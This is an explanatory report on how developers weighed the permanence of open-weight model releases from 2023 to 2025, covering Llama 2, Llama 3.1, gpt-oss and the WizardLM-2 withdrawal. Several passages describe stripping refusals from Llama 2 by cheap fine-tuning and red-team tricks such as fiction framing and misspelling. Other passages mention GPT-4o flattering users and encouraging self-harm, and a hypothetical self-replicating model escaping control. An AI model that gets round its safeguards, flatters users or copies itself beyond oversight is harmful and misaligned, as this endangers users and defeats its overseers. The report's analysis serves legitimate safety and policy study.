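# How AI developers addressed the permanence of open-weight releases, 2023–2025

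## What cannot be undone once model weights are published

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI all released models this way between 2023 and 2025. After such a release, the developer cannot recall the copies, force an update on them or revoke anyone's access. Participants in the debate over open models call this irreversibility, or permanence. Hardly anyone disputes that releases are permanent, but developers and their critics disagree about how much this should count when a company decides whether to publish. It is even less clear whether permanence has changed what any developer tested, delayed or withheld.

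### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Training, which sets the numbers, is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less and requires no contact with the developer. Most companies that publish weights keep their training data and training code private, so the report prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source". Meta calls its Llama models open source, although their licence restricts what users may do.

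Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. This learned behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so it can be weakened by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as adapting them to a minority language or to legal drafting, but the same procedure removes refusals if the examples show the model complying with requests it was trained to refuse. Examples from a specialist field can also add skills the model lacked. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally damaged a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

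Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. Hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers, are also vulnerable. Users can get forbidden answers from them with carefully worded prompts, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers may use to weaken the safeguards. But these attacks pass through the developer's servers, where the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

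### Which powers end at download

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that after launch the developer of a hosted model can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. The table compares these powers, and the power to repair the model itself, with what remains of them once people have downloaded the weights.

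| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The developer runs the filters and can tighten them at any time | The developer can supply filters, and the user can switch them off |
| Monitor use | Requests pass through the developer's servers | The developer sees nothing of copies running elsewhere |
| Suspend a user | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
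| Patch the model | A new version replaces the old one for everybody | The developer can publish a new version, and nobody has to adopt it |
| Withdraw the model | The developer turns it off | The developer can delete its own download page, and existing copies go on working |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

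Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can remove a model even after people have downloaded it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal stops few determined people, who can find a copy on another site or already have one on disk. Permanence also benefits users. Once they hold the weights, no supplier can change the model or take it away, which is a large part of the case Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made for open release in 2024.

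### An attempted withdrawal: WizardLM-2

Microsoft tried to withdraw an open-weight model in April 2024. A Beijing-based group of its researchers announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models in three sizes, in a launch note dated 15 April. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose weights Mistral had published days before. Within hours, Microsoft had deleted the new model from GitHub and Hugging Face.

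Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had not been tested for toxicity before release, and there is no sign that anyone had found a danger in it. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduced the team's public apology of 16 April, in which the researchers wrote that they had "accidentally missed" the test, a required step. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) excerpted a report by The Information that Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication. An employee told The Information that the board tests whether a model can perform harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

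404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet. The Hugging Face page for one of those copies, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads over the preceding month when it was archived in July 2026, more than two years after the deletion. That figure counts downloads, not people, but it suggests the model was still in circulation.

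Companies also sold access to the withdrawn model from their own servers. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists 18 November 2026 as the end of service for *WizardLM-2 8x22B* on its marketplace, over two and a half years after Microsoft withdrew the model. Third parties can stop hosting a model when they lose interest or somebody persuades them, but this does not affect files already downloaded.

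In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for a text-to-speech model from its *VibeVoice* (2025) project page, explaining that it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". The page still linked to the weights of one version. A Hugging Face user also offers a copy of VibeVoice duplicated from another user's re-upload.

### Release, harm and licence

People arguing about permanence tend to conflate irreversible releases, irreversible harms, and licences that users can break.

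Whether copies of a released model can be recalled is a separate question from whether the release causes irreversible harm, such as a death. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, but the reversal would have come too late for any user who had already acted on the model's encouragement to self-harm. The release of WizardLM-2 was permanent, but there is no evidence that it caused irreversible harm. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* even suggests that the model would have done well on the missing test. OctoAI, a hosting company, had the model tested on 9,900 prompts and reported a score of 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral base model on which it was built.

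That result deserves some caution because OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 at the time. Its table also gives an older Mixtral model an overall score of 92.93, although that model's category scores average about 98.5, so only the comparison with the base model is useful. The prompts tested how offensive the model's answers were as released, not what someone might turn it into by fine-tuning. Still, the case is a useful reminder that permanence removes the means of stopping a harm and lengthens the time in which one can happen, but whether a harm follows depends on what the model can do.

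Meta's licence terms for Llama forbid military use and espionage. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, including two under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Meta called any such use unauthorised, but Pomfret and Pang noted that because the weights were public, the company had "limited ways of enforcing" its terms. A licence can still influence a business with assets and a reputation to protect, but it does little to restrain users whom the courts cannot reach or the developer cannot identify.

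Meta kept a legal right over Llama 2 that it could rarely enforce, but OpenAI kept no general right to recall gpt-oss, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence text, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), grants every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce, modify and distribute the work, although the patent licence lapses for anyone who sues over patents in the work. The Hugging Face copy of WizardLM-2 8x22B carries the same licence, so the people who re-uploaded that model appear to have had the right to do so.

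### Marginal and absolute risk

Whether a permanent release is acceptable depends partly on whether one considers its marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other resources already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a harmful task. Of these, 10 would succeed using textbooks and a search engine, and 30 would succeed using the best model already available for download. A company now proposes to publish a better model, with which 32 would succeed. The release's marginal risk is the 2 additional successes, which the company may reasonably call small. Its absolute risk is all 32 successes, and the company has to ask whether that is tolerable regardless of what its competitors have published. The model's uplift, the improvement it gives a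 person over a stated baseline, is 2 in 1,000 if the baseline is the older model and 22 in 1,000 if the baseline is textbooks and a search engine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up. If five companies in turn each add 2 successes, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the total rises from 30 to 40. A regulator or the companies themselves could in principle reverse some of those steps if the models were hosted, but published weights stay in the baseline permanently.

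### The releases and documents compared

The comparison covers four developers over about two years.

- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2, which Meta (2023) announced on the 18th as free for research and commercial use.
- September 2023: Mistral, a French start-up, releases Mistral 7B, its first model.
- February 2024: Google releases Gemma, a family of small open-weight models.
- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg publishes a letter arguing for open-source AI.
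- February 2025: Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on when it would hold a model back.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

### Four tests

A developer can acknowledge that release is permanent without letting that affect its decision. Permanence is a constraint only if it could change the decision. Publication alone doesn't show whether it could have, because a developer may publish after its model passes a demanding check or without ever running one. The evidence has to come from what each developer wrote and did before release, and four questions help to sort it.

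1. Does the developer state that release is permanent? A statement commits nobody to anything, so by itself it is an acknowledgement. It matters because a developer can hardly weigh a fact it leaves out of its reasoning. OpenAI passes easily: in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) it wrote that after release it could neither add mitigations nor revoke access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already remarked that weights cannot be pulled back.

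2. Does the developer test differently because of it? Tests of a hosted model can assume that the filters and refusals will stay in place. For published weights that assumption fails, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly makes analysis of malicious fine-tuning a requirement of any worst-case assessment. A developer that tests only the model as shipped has no way of learning that an altered copy would be dangerous, so permanence cannot affect its choice. One that attacks its own model first might get an answer it does not want.

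3. Does the developer set a condition for withholding the weights? An alarming test result changes nothing if the developer remains free to publish anyway. A condition fixed in advance names the finding that would stop a release, and outsiders can later check the decision against it. The condition also has to be one that a real model could meet. If the bar is so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, the developer has described a constraint without accepting one.

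4. Does the developer allow for later change? The developer of a hosted model can leave some questions open at launch, because it can act on the answers when they arrive. With published weights, every improvement in fine-tuning methods or in the tools people attach to a model also improves the copies already in circulation. A developer could allow for this by requiring a margin between what the model can do on the day of testing and the level it regards as dangerous. It could also release in stages, giving access to a few groups first while it can still stop, though this catches only the problems that appear before the final stage.

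## Meta's reasons for releasing Llama 2 in 2023

Meta had lost control of one set of weights before it released Llama 2. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers who applied for access. Within days someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that posted it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later said the attempt to keep the model private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

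*How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes the argument inside Meta over what to do after its Llama model leaked. Developers had taken to the leaked model, and some wrote to Meta's leaders asking for an open release. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research, were in favour. Other executives asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and whether it would be legally liable if somebody used the model for hacking. After weeks of calls, Zuckerberg decided to release the model openly. LeCun remembers him saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

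### The senators' letter

Six weeks before the launch, on 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, warned Zuckerberg in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". They thought companies could update and control hosted models more effectively when abuse came to light. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

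The senators accepted that outside researchers help to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that keeping AI expertise inside a few firms could stifle competition. But they asked whether Meta had any guidelines for when a model should not be available to the public, and why it could not give researchers access through its own servers instead. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" but otherwise declined to comment.

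### Three premises

Meta made its public case for Llama 2 in a launch announcement, a research paper, a guide for developers and a round of interviews. Put together, the argument has three premises:

- More scrutiny finds more faults, so an open model becomes safer.
- Wide access spreads the benefits of an expensive technology.
- Current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Meta wrote in the announcement that developers and researchers would stress-test the models and solve problems "fast, as a community". It added in its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) that without open release, safety work would be limited to what a few large companies attempted by themselves. *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023) compared the process to open-source software, where people who find a flaw can share the fix and others can use it to harden their systems.

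The comparison holds for users who want the solution. A firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on Llama 2 has good reason to install a corrected version, but a fraudster whose copy writes convincing scam letters does not, and Meta cannot make him install it. Scrutiny can therefore improve the next model and help well-meaning users of Llama 2, but it does little to reduce deliberate misuse of existing copies.

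Meta's argument for access rested on the cost of training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the whole family of models took 3.3 million hours on specialised chips. Once Meta had paid for this, nobody else needed to, and small businesses could build on the result. The paper also counts the saving in carbon emissions as a benefit, since training had produced an estimated 539 tonnes. Researchers had already made more than 100,000 requests to Meta for the first LLaMA.

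Meta placed more restrictions on its largest competitors. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a rival language model. Meta's commercial motives don't make its argument for access wrong, though, and start-ups that could not train such a model themselves did gain something. Zuckerberg made that argument at greater length in his 2024 letter.

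### The argument that current models are too weak

Unlike scrutiny or access, the claim that the model was weak explains why a company should accept a risk it cannot later correct. If a model cannot contribute to a catastrophe, the developer loses little by being unable to recall it.

Clegg made this claim repeatedly in the week of the launch. On BBC radio, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), he said that warnings of existential risk concerned models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not yet exist. He said Meta's models were "far, far, far short of that" and in many ways "quite stupid". Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the British government's AI review, had likened the release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called that "complete hyperbole" and pointed out that other developers were publishing models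 all the time.

He told Axios (*Meta's double-headed Llama*, 2023) that Llama 2 did not belong with "frontier models", meaning highly capable models in risky fields. Published scores support his claim about relative ability. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, close to the 70.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but well behind the 86.4 of GPT-4. The gap with GPT-4 was wider on a coding test, where Llama 2 scored 29.9 and GPT-4 scored 67.0.

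In a July 2023 Financial Times article, quoted in National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*, Clegg wrote that future advances "may necessitate a different response", but that there was time for "both the technology and the guardrails to develop". On this view, although the release of a weak model would be permanent, Meta could still decide differently about a strong one later.

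This is a respectable argument, and I don't expect any later discovery about fine-tuning to turn a 2023 chatbot into the autonomous system Clegg had in mind.

However, Clegg's argument did not address the harms raised in the senators' letter, which were spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. A model needs no autonomy and little intelligence to contribute to these. Meta relied on its safety training and its licence to guard against them.

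### What Meta tested before release

Meta released Llama 2 as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as Llama 2-Chat, which had further training in how to answer questions and when to refuse. Annotators wrote hostile prompts and safe answers for the chat model to imitate. They also picked the safest of several answers the model gave to the same prompt, and Meta trained it to produce answers like those. Touvron and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000, which an early version wrote and a later version refused to write.

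More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside firms, red-teamed the Llama 2 models, meaning they tried to get forbidden answers from them. They disguised requests as fiction, misspelled words and drew out conversations. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour on the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. This improvement is useful to anyone who uses the model as supplied, but the paper's sections on safety and release don't describe any test of a model fine-tuned as an attacker might, like the tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss.

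The testers also looked at nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues write that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated", but give no figures. Mitigation through safety training offers little reassurance in a permanent release, because someone can fine-tune it away. Marginal findings before mitigation are more reassuring, because they suggest that there was little for an attacker to uncover. But this depends on the testers' expertise. The paper's list of their specialities, which may be incomplete, includes cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing, but neither biology nor chemistry.

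Meta also released the base model, so an attacker did not have to remove the chat version's refusals. On a benchmark of toxic language, 24.6% of the largest base model's outputs counted as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Meta had chosen not to filter the training data aggressively, partly so that developers could adapt the base model to tasks such as detecting hate speech. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to add their own safety measures before deploying the base model.

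Meta's guide likewise made developers responsible for assessing the risks of their products. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) said this placed "a huge amount of trust" in them and that even well-intentioned developers might struggle, but concluded that it was not too much to ask. That seems fair for people building products, but it doesn't apply to people who want the model to do harm.

### The withheld 34B model

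Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights, and released all but the 34B. A footnote in the paper attributes the 34B's delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Training it had taken just over a million chip-hours, nearly a third of the total for the family, so Meta was holding back an expensive model.

Meta apparently never released the 34B model under the Llama 2 name. New America listed only the other three sizes in November 2023, as did the survey *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* in May 2024. However, in August 2023 Meta released Code Llama, a programming model built on Llama 2, in sizes that included 34B, so a close relative of the withheld model reached the public within weeks.

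The footnote is the best evidence from the launch that an unfinished safety check could stop a Meta release. Touvron and colleagues do not give permanence as the reason for holding back the 34B, though one would hope that a developer that takes permanence seriously would wait. Permanence also explains the decision rather poorly, because anyone could download the more capable 70B on launch day. The 34B scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 54.8 for the 13B and 68.9 for the 70B.

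Withholding the 34B model therefore kept little or no new ability from the public. The red team's remaining work would mostly have shown how well the model refused harmful requests, and users could remove the refusals anyway. Meta was willing to wait for a test to finish, at least for a model it could do without. The delay doesn't show whether Meta would have withheld its best model after a bad result.

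### Uncensored copies and Zuckerberg's reply

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that "uncensored" versions of the 7B model, which users had altered to remove its refusals, were on public code repositories within two days of the launch. An uncensored version of the 70B model cost about $200 to make. They estimate that renting enough computing power to train the original would have cost $3 million to $6 million.

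Gopal and colleagues gave 17 people access to the 70B chat model and an uncensored version, and told them to ask openly for help with a biological weapon. The original model almost always refused, while the uncensored version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, although the researchers, who could recognise the model's errors, got further. The experiment is convincing evidence that the refusals could be removed. It is weaker evidence that the model gave more help than a search engine would, because no group worked with a search engine alone. The paper's main warning is about more capable future models.

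Zuckerberg heard a similar objection in person on 13 September 2023, at a closed Senate forum on AI. According to the Press Herald, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of social media companies, said his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the altered model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Two people familiar with the meeting said Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. Meta declined to comment.

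Zuckerberg reportedly replied with an argument about marginal risk. The argument could hold even if someone removed the model's refusals, as long as its answers added nothing important to what a web search provides. Researchers could test this by giving one group the altered model and another group only a search engine, but Meta's account of its weapons tests includes no such comparison, and the newspaper's report of the forum mentions none from Harris either.

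In his prepared remarks for the same event, Zuckerberg listed Meta's safeguards, including red teaming, safety training and filters that cloud companies would add to the systems "most people will actually use". Those measures help the majority who use the model as supplied, but Harris was talking about the few who would spend $800 to change it.

### Llama 2 and the four tests

Meta did not say that release is permanent in either the launch announcement or the paper's passage on release strategy, although the leak had demonstrated this and the senators had just raised it. The closest it came was a licence clause that lets Meta terminate the rights of anyone who breaks the terms. They must then delete the model, but Meta has to rely on them to do so.

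The permanence of an open release did not visibly change how Meta tested the models either. Touvron and colleagues describe red teaming as something other developers had already done for their language models. Meta's red teaming was large, but it examined the models as supplied.

Meta insisted on finishing its red teaming but named no result that would lead it to withhold the weights. Zuckerberg told the Senate forum that people at Meta were not "zealots" about openness and that the company would reconsider if systems came "close to the level of superintelligence". He did not say how Meta would recognise that point, and a model could become very dangerous well before reaching it.

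Meta promised updated versions, and Clegg expected guardrails to mature along with the technology. Neither would affect a copy of Llama 2 that someone downloaded in July 2023. Meta also described no safety margin for better fine-tuning methods or tools that might later make that copy more capable.

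## Zuckerberg's 2024 open-source letter and the Llama 3.1 release

By the summer of 2024 Meta could no longer defend open release by pointing out how weak its models were. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with about 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The largest Llama 2 had scored 68.9 on MMLU, an exam-style test, and Zuckerberg had said in April that the 405B was already scoring around 85 while still in training. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a safety post published with the models, Meta called the 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The blogger thezvi, in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, considered that description generous and ranked the model behind the best closed ones for practical purposes. Even so, Meta was now claiming frontier status for the 405B, whereas Nick Clegg had defended Llama 2 a year earlier by saying that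 it did not belong with frontier models.

Zuckerberg instead argued in a letter published the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", that open models would be safer than closed ones even as they became powerful.

### Permanence as a benefit to users

In the part of the letter addressed to developers, Zuckerberg wrote that many organisations do not want a closed provider to be able to change their model, alter the terms of use or stop serving them. A company that releases a model loses these powers once people download the weights. Zuckerberg was presenting this irreversibility as a benefit to users and a reason to choose Llama.

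It is a good reason. A hospital that spends months checking how well a model summarises patient notes needs to know that it will be using the same model next year. If another company hosts the model, that company can update it overnight or retire it, and the hospital then has to start checking again. If the hospital holds the weights, the model changes only when the hospital decides to change it. For a customer like this, it would be a defect if Meta could recall the model.

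Zuckerberg's feelings about open source came from Meta's dealings with Apple, which had blocked features that Meta wanted to offer on iPhones. In an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Podcast), he said he feared that a handful of companies with closed models would be "able to tell you what you can build".

The benefit was narrower for the 405B model than the letter implies. The model needs two servers with eight high-end chips each to run at the usual 16-bit precision, according to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In *Meta unleashes its Llama*, Platformer therefore expected most developers to use it through one of the 25 companies that had agreed to host it. Those developers don't hold the weights, and their host can drop the model, although they can then move to another host that offers it. Owning the weights also doesn't entitle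 anyone to the next version. Zuckerberg told Patel that people could improve a given Llama only so far before they needed Meta's next generation. A year later, he was less sure that Meta would keep publishing everything, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025).

Zuckerberg does not treat permanence as a drawback anywhere in the letter. Neither he nor Meta's safety post mentions that Meta will be unable to withdraw Llama 3.1 if something goes wrong. Others raised the point within a day or so. Platformer pointed out that Meta lost control of the model as soon as it went online, while its rivals could still shut their systems down. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI, wrote in a post that thezvi reproduced that releasing the weights was "a decision that can never be undone". Meta cannot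 take the model away from a hospital or from a fraudster, so a full accounting would have counted permanence as both a benefit and a drawback.

### Unintentional harm and the example of Linux

Zuckerberg begins the letter's safety argument by dividing harms into two kinds. Unintentional harm occurs when an AI system does damage that the people running it did not intend. His examples range from bad health advice to models that copy themselves onto other machines. Intentional harm occurs when somebody uses a model to hurt people. He thought unintentional harm covered most of what people worry about, including most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios".

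Zuckerberg argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because more people can examine them and find their faults. "Historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason," he wrote, as quoted in Time. His main example was Linux, a free operating system that began as an underdog against the closed versions of Unix sold by large technology companies. According to CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024), Linux spread because it was free, developers could alter the code, and volunteers fixed problems without pay. It became the standard for cloud servers and Android phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way.

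Open-source software becomes more secure when an outsider reads the code and finds a flaw, someone fixes it, and users install the fix. Each step is harder with published weights, though to different degrees.

The first difficulty is that a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model that way. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told Wired that AI models differ from other open-source software because people cannot scrutinise them in the same way. Outsiders mostly have to find faults by testing the model, without the training data, which Meta did not release. But having the weights lets them run experiments that no hosted service would allow, without asking anyone's permission. An open model gets more scrutiny than a closed one, even if it gets less than Linux does.

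Corrections to a model are also less reliable than corrections to software. A programmer can replace a faulty line, but a model usually needs further training, which may fix the examples people found and miss similar ones. The alternative is to put a filter around the model, such as Llama Guard 3, which Meta released with Llama 3.1. Meta reported that the filter reduced rule-breaking answers by 65% on average across its tests. When it checked both requests and answers in English, rule-breaking answers fell by 86%, but refusals of harmless requests roughly doubled.

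Permanence most directly affects whether users install fixes. Nobody can recall old copies of Linux either, and many servers run versions with known security holes. The system works tolerably well because a faulty server usually harms its owner as well as others, so the owner wants the fix. The same is true of much unintentional harm from AI models, so for such harm the comparison with Linux holds reasonably well and Meta's inability to force an update does fairly little damage.

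Zuckerberg places self-replication in the same category, but if a model had begun copying itself onto other people's machines, a corrected version would help only where somebody controlled a copy and chose to replace it. A company that hosted its model could shut down its servers at the first sign of trouble, though once a copy had escaped, it would be no better off than Meta. With an open model, each operator would have to shut down its own copy, and one careless operator may be enough to let the model escape. Linux improved because its users could recover from break-ins and learn from them. That method suits faults that cause small accidents first, but a self-replicating model may cause a large accident without any small ones before it.

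### Larger actors checking smaller ones

A fix does not stop people who intend harm, as the release of Llama 2 had already shown, so Zuckerberg needed another remedy for intentional misuse. He started by asking whether a model enables more harm than a quick web search. But he acknowledged that individuals might someday use AI to devise ways of causing harm that nobody could look up. From then on, he wrote, safety would depend on the balance of power.

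Zuckerberg's argument was roughly that open release gives everybody models of a similar generation. Governments and large institutions have far more computing power than criminals or terrorists, so in his view they could run more copies of those models for longer, and find and stop what the small groups attempt. He preferred a world in which AI is everywhere so that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors".

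Patel had asked him in April how this would work. Zuckerberg replied that a weaker AI attacking a system protected by a stronger one "will succeed less". As an example, he said that a hacker who travelled back two years with today's knowledge of security holes could break into almost anything, and that an intelligent enough AI might find the same holes by itself. He said open source protects society because fixes reach banks, hospitals and governments together instead of staying inside one company's products.

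This is also the best reply to the problem of old copies, because defenders can fix the systems that an old model would be used to attack. If someone kept a 2024 copy of Llama for hacking, within two years defenders would have closed many of the holes it could exploit. The release would still be permanent, but it would become less dangerous over time.

For that to happen, defenders have to act quickly, but many hospitals and small firms install updates late. Defenders also need enough computing power to stop simultaneous attacks. In a hypothetical case where stopping an attack takes 100 times the computing power of mounting it, a defender with 1,000 times as much computing power as any one attacker can stop only ten attacks at once. An open release also increases the number of attackers, so having more computing power than each of them does not guarantee that a defender can stop them all.

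Zuckerberg's evidence came from Meta's social networks, where its AI systems catch material from less sophisticated opponents. He told Patel that even against governments trying to interfere in elections, Meta was "at least winning that arms race currently". But those opponents have to post on Facebook or Instagram, where Meta keeps the control it gives up when someone downloads Llama. Its record is good evidence that a large company can beat smaller attackers who must use its platforms, but much weaker evidence about attackers who can operate elsewhere.

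Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. Most studies of uplift cannot settle the question, because they compare attackers who have a model with attackers who do not. To test Zuckerberg's claim, researchers would also have to give defenders a model and more computing power, and see which side won.

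### Where defence costs more than attack

Patel asked, "What if bioweapons aren't like that?" Zuckerberg answered that he didn't know "that everything in the world is like that" and that it made sense for the most worried people to focus on biology.

The balance-of-power argument is weakest for biological misuse, where a mistake would be most harmful and hardest to reverse. Defenders cannot patch people against a new virus the way they patch software. An attacker who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect the outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. AI may well speed up vaccine design, but even a government with a million times the attacker's computing power would have to wait for clinical trials and manufacturing while people fell ill.

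The best reply for someone who shares Zuckerberg's view is that attackers face slow physical work too. They have to obtain the organism, grow it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, and they can fail or get caught at any point. A language model helps only with the knowledge. Governments can also control materials and equipment, which gives defenders something like the chokepoint Meta has on Facebook. This reply is sound as long as materials and manual skill are what hold attackers back. It becomes weaker as models get better at explaining why an experiment failed, which was Patel's example.

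Zuckerberg himself suggested trying "to not train certain knowledge into the model". This would be harder to undo after download than training the model to refuse, because removing the refusals would not supply the missing knowledge, though fine-tuning on specialist texts could restore some of it. It is unclear whether Meta tried this with Llama 3.1. The safety section of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains only one example of filtering training data, which concerns personal information.

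He also told Patel that he worried less about widespread AI than about one untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everybody else. This is a serious concern, and such a concentration of power might be as hard to undo as a release. It is a reason to accept the risk of misuse to avoid something worse, but it doesn't show that large institutions could stop a biological attack.

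### Whether rival states would steal closed models

Rival states are large actors themselves, so Zuckerberg made a separate argument about them. Some Americans wanted companies to keep their best models closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg thought this would fail because America's adversaries are good at espionage and most technology companies are not secure enough to keep them out. He argued that closed models would leave the leading systems with a few big companies and hostile governments, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

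If he was right, the permanence of an open release did not increase the danger from those governments, because a company cannot recall a stolen copy either. His low opinion of security at AI companies was common. Thezvi, who rejected most of this part of the letter, agreed that their security was "woefully inadequate".

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whose response thezvi quoted, supported the release of the 405B but not the theft argument for it. He pointed out that a state that steals a model keeps it secret, whereas publication gives it to everyone, including criminals and small groups who could never have stolen it. He also thought theft was preventable. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing when somebody copies them out. The first objection is stronger because it holds even if every major government has stolen a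 copy, since the theft argument shows at most that open release gives a few capable states little they couldn't steal.

If companies cannot protect their weights, as the letter argues, then a model too dangerous to publish is also too dangerous to keep on a server, and the time to stop is before training it. Zuckerberg did not draw this conclusion, but Thezvi did. The letter's argument is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement to Patel in April that Meta might withhold a future model, since the letter implies that rival states would soon have that model anyway.

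### The hacking study

Meta published more safety testing with Llama 3.1 than it had with Llama 2, including two studies that compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Such comparisons were missing in 2023, when Zuckerberg told the Senate forum that anyone could find dangerous information online.

For the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experienced in attacking computer systems and 31 with technical jobs but no such background. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers randomised which machine came first and divided each attack into four phases: discovering what services the machine ran, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full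 control.

| | Phases completed with the model | Average time per phase with the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 39, against 32 without it (22% more) | 9 min 12 s shorter | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s shorter | 0.75 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and these were far above it. No novice took full control of a machine, with or without the model. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent".

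The result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that with so few participants they could detect only large differences, so they could have missed a real improvement of a fifth among novices. Participants always used the model in the second hour, which may have raised their scores because they had just had an hour's practice, or lowered them because some sessions ran late and people had meetings to go to. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site, so the study is a poor guide to harder targets.

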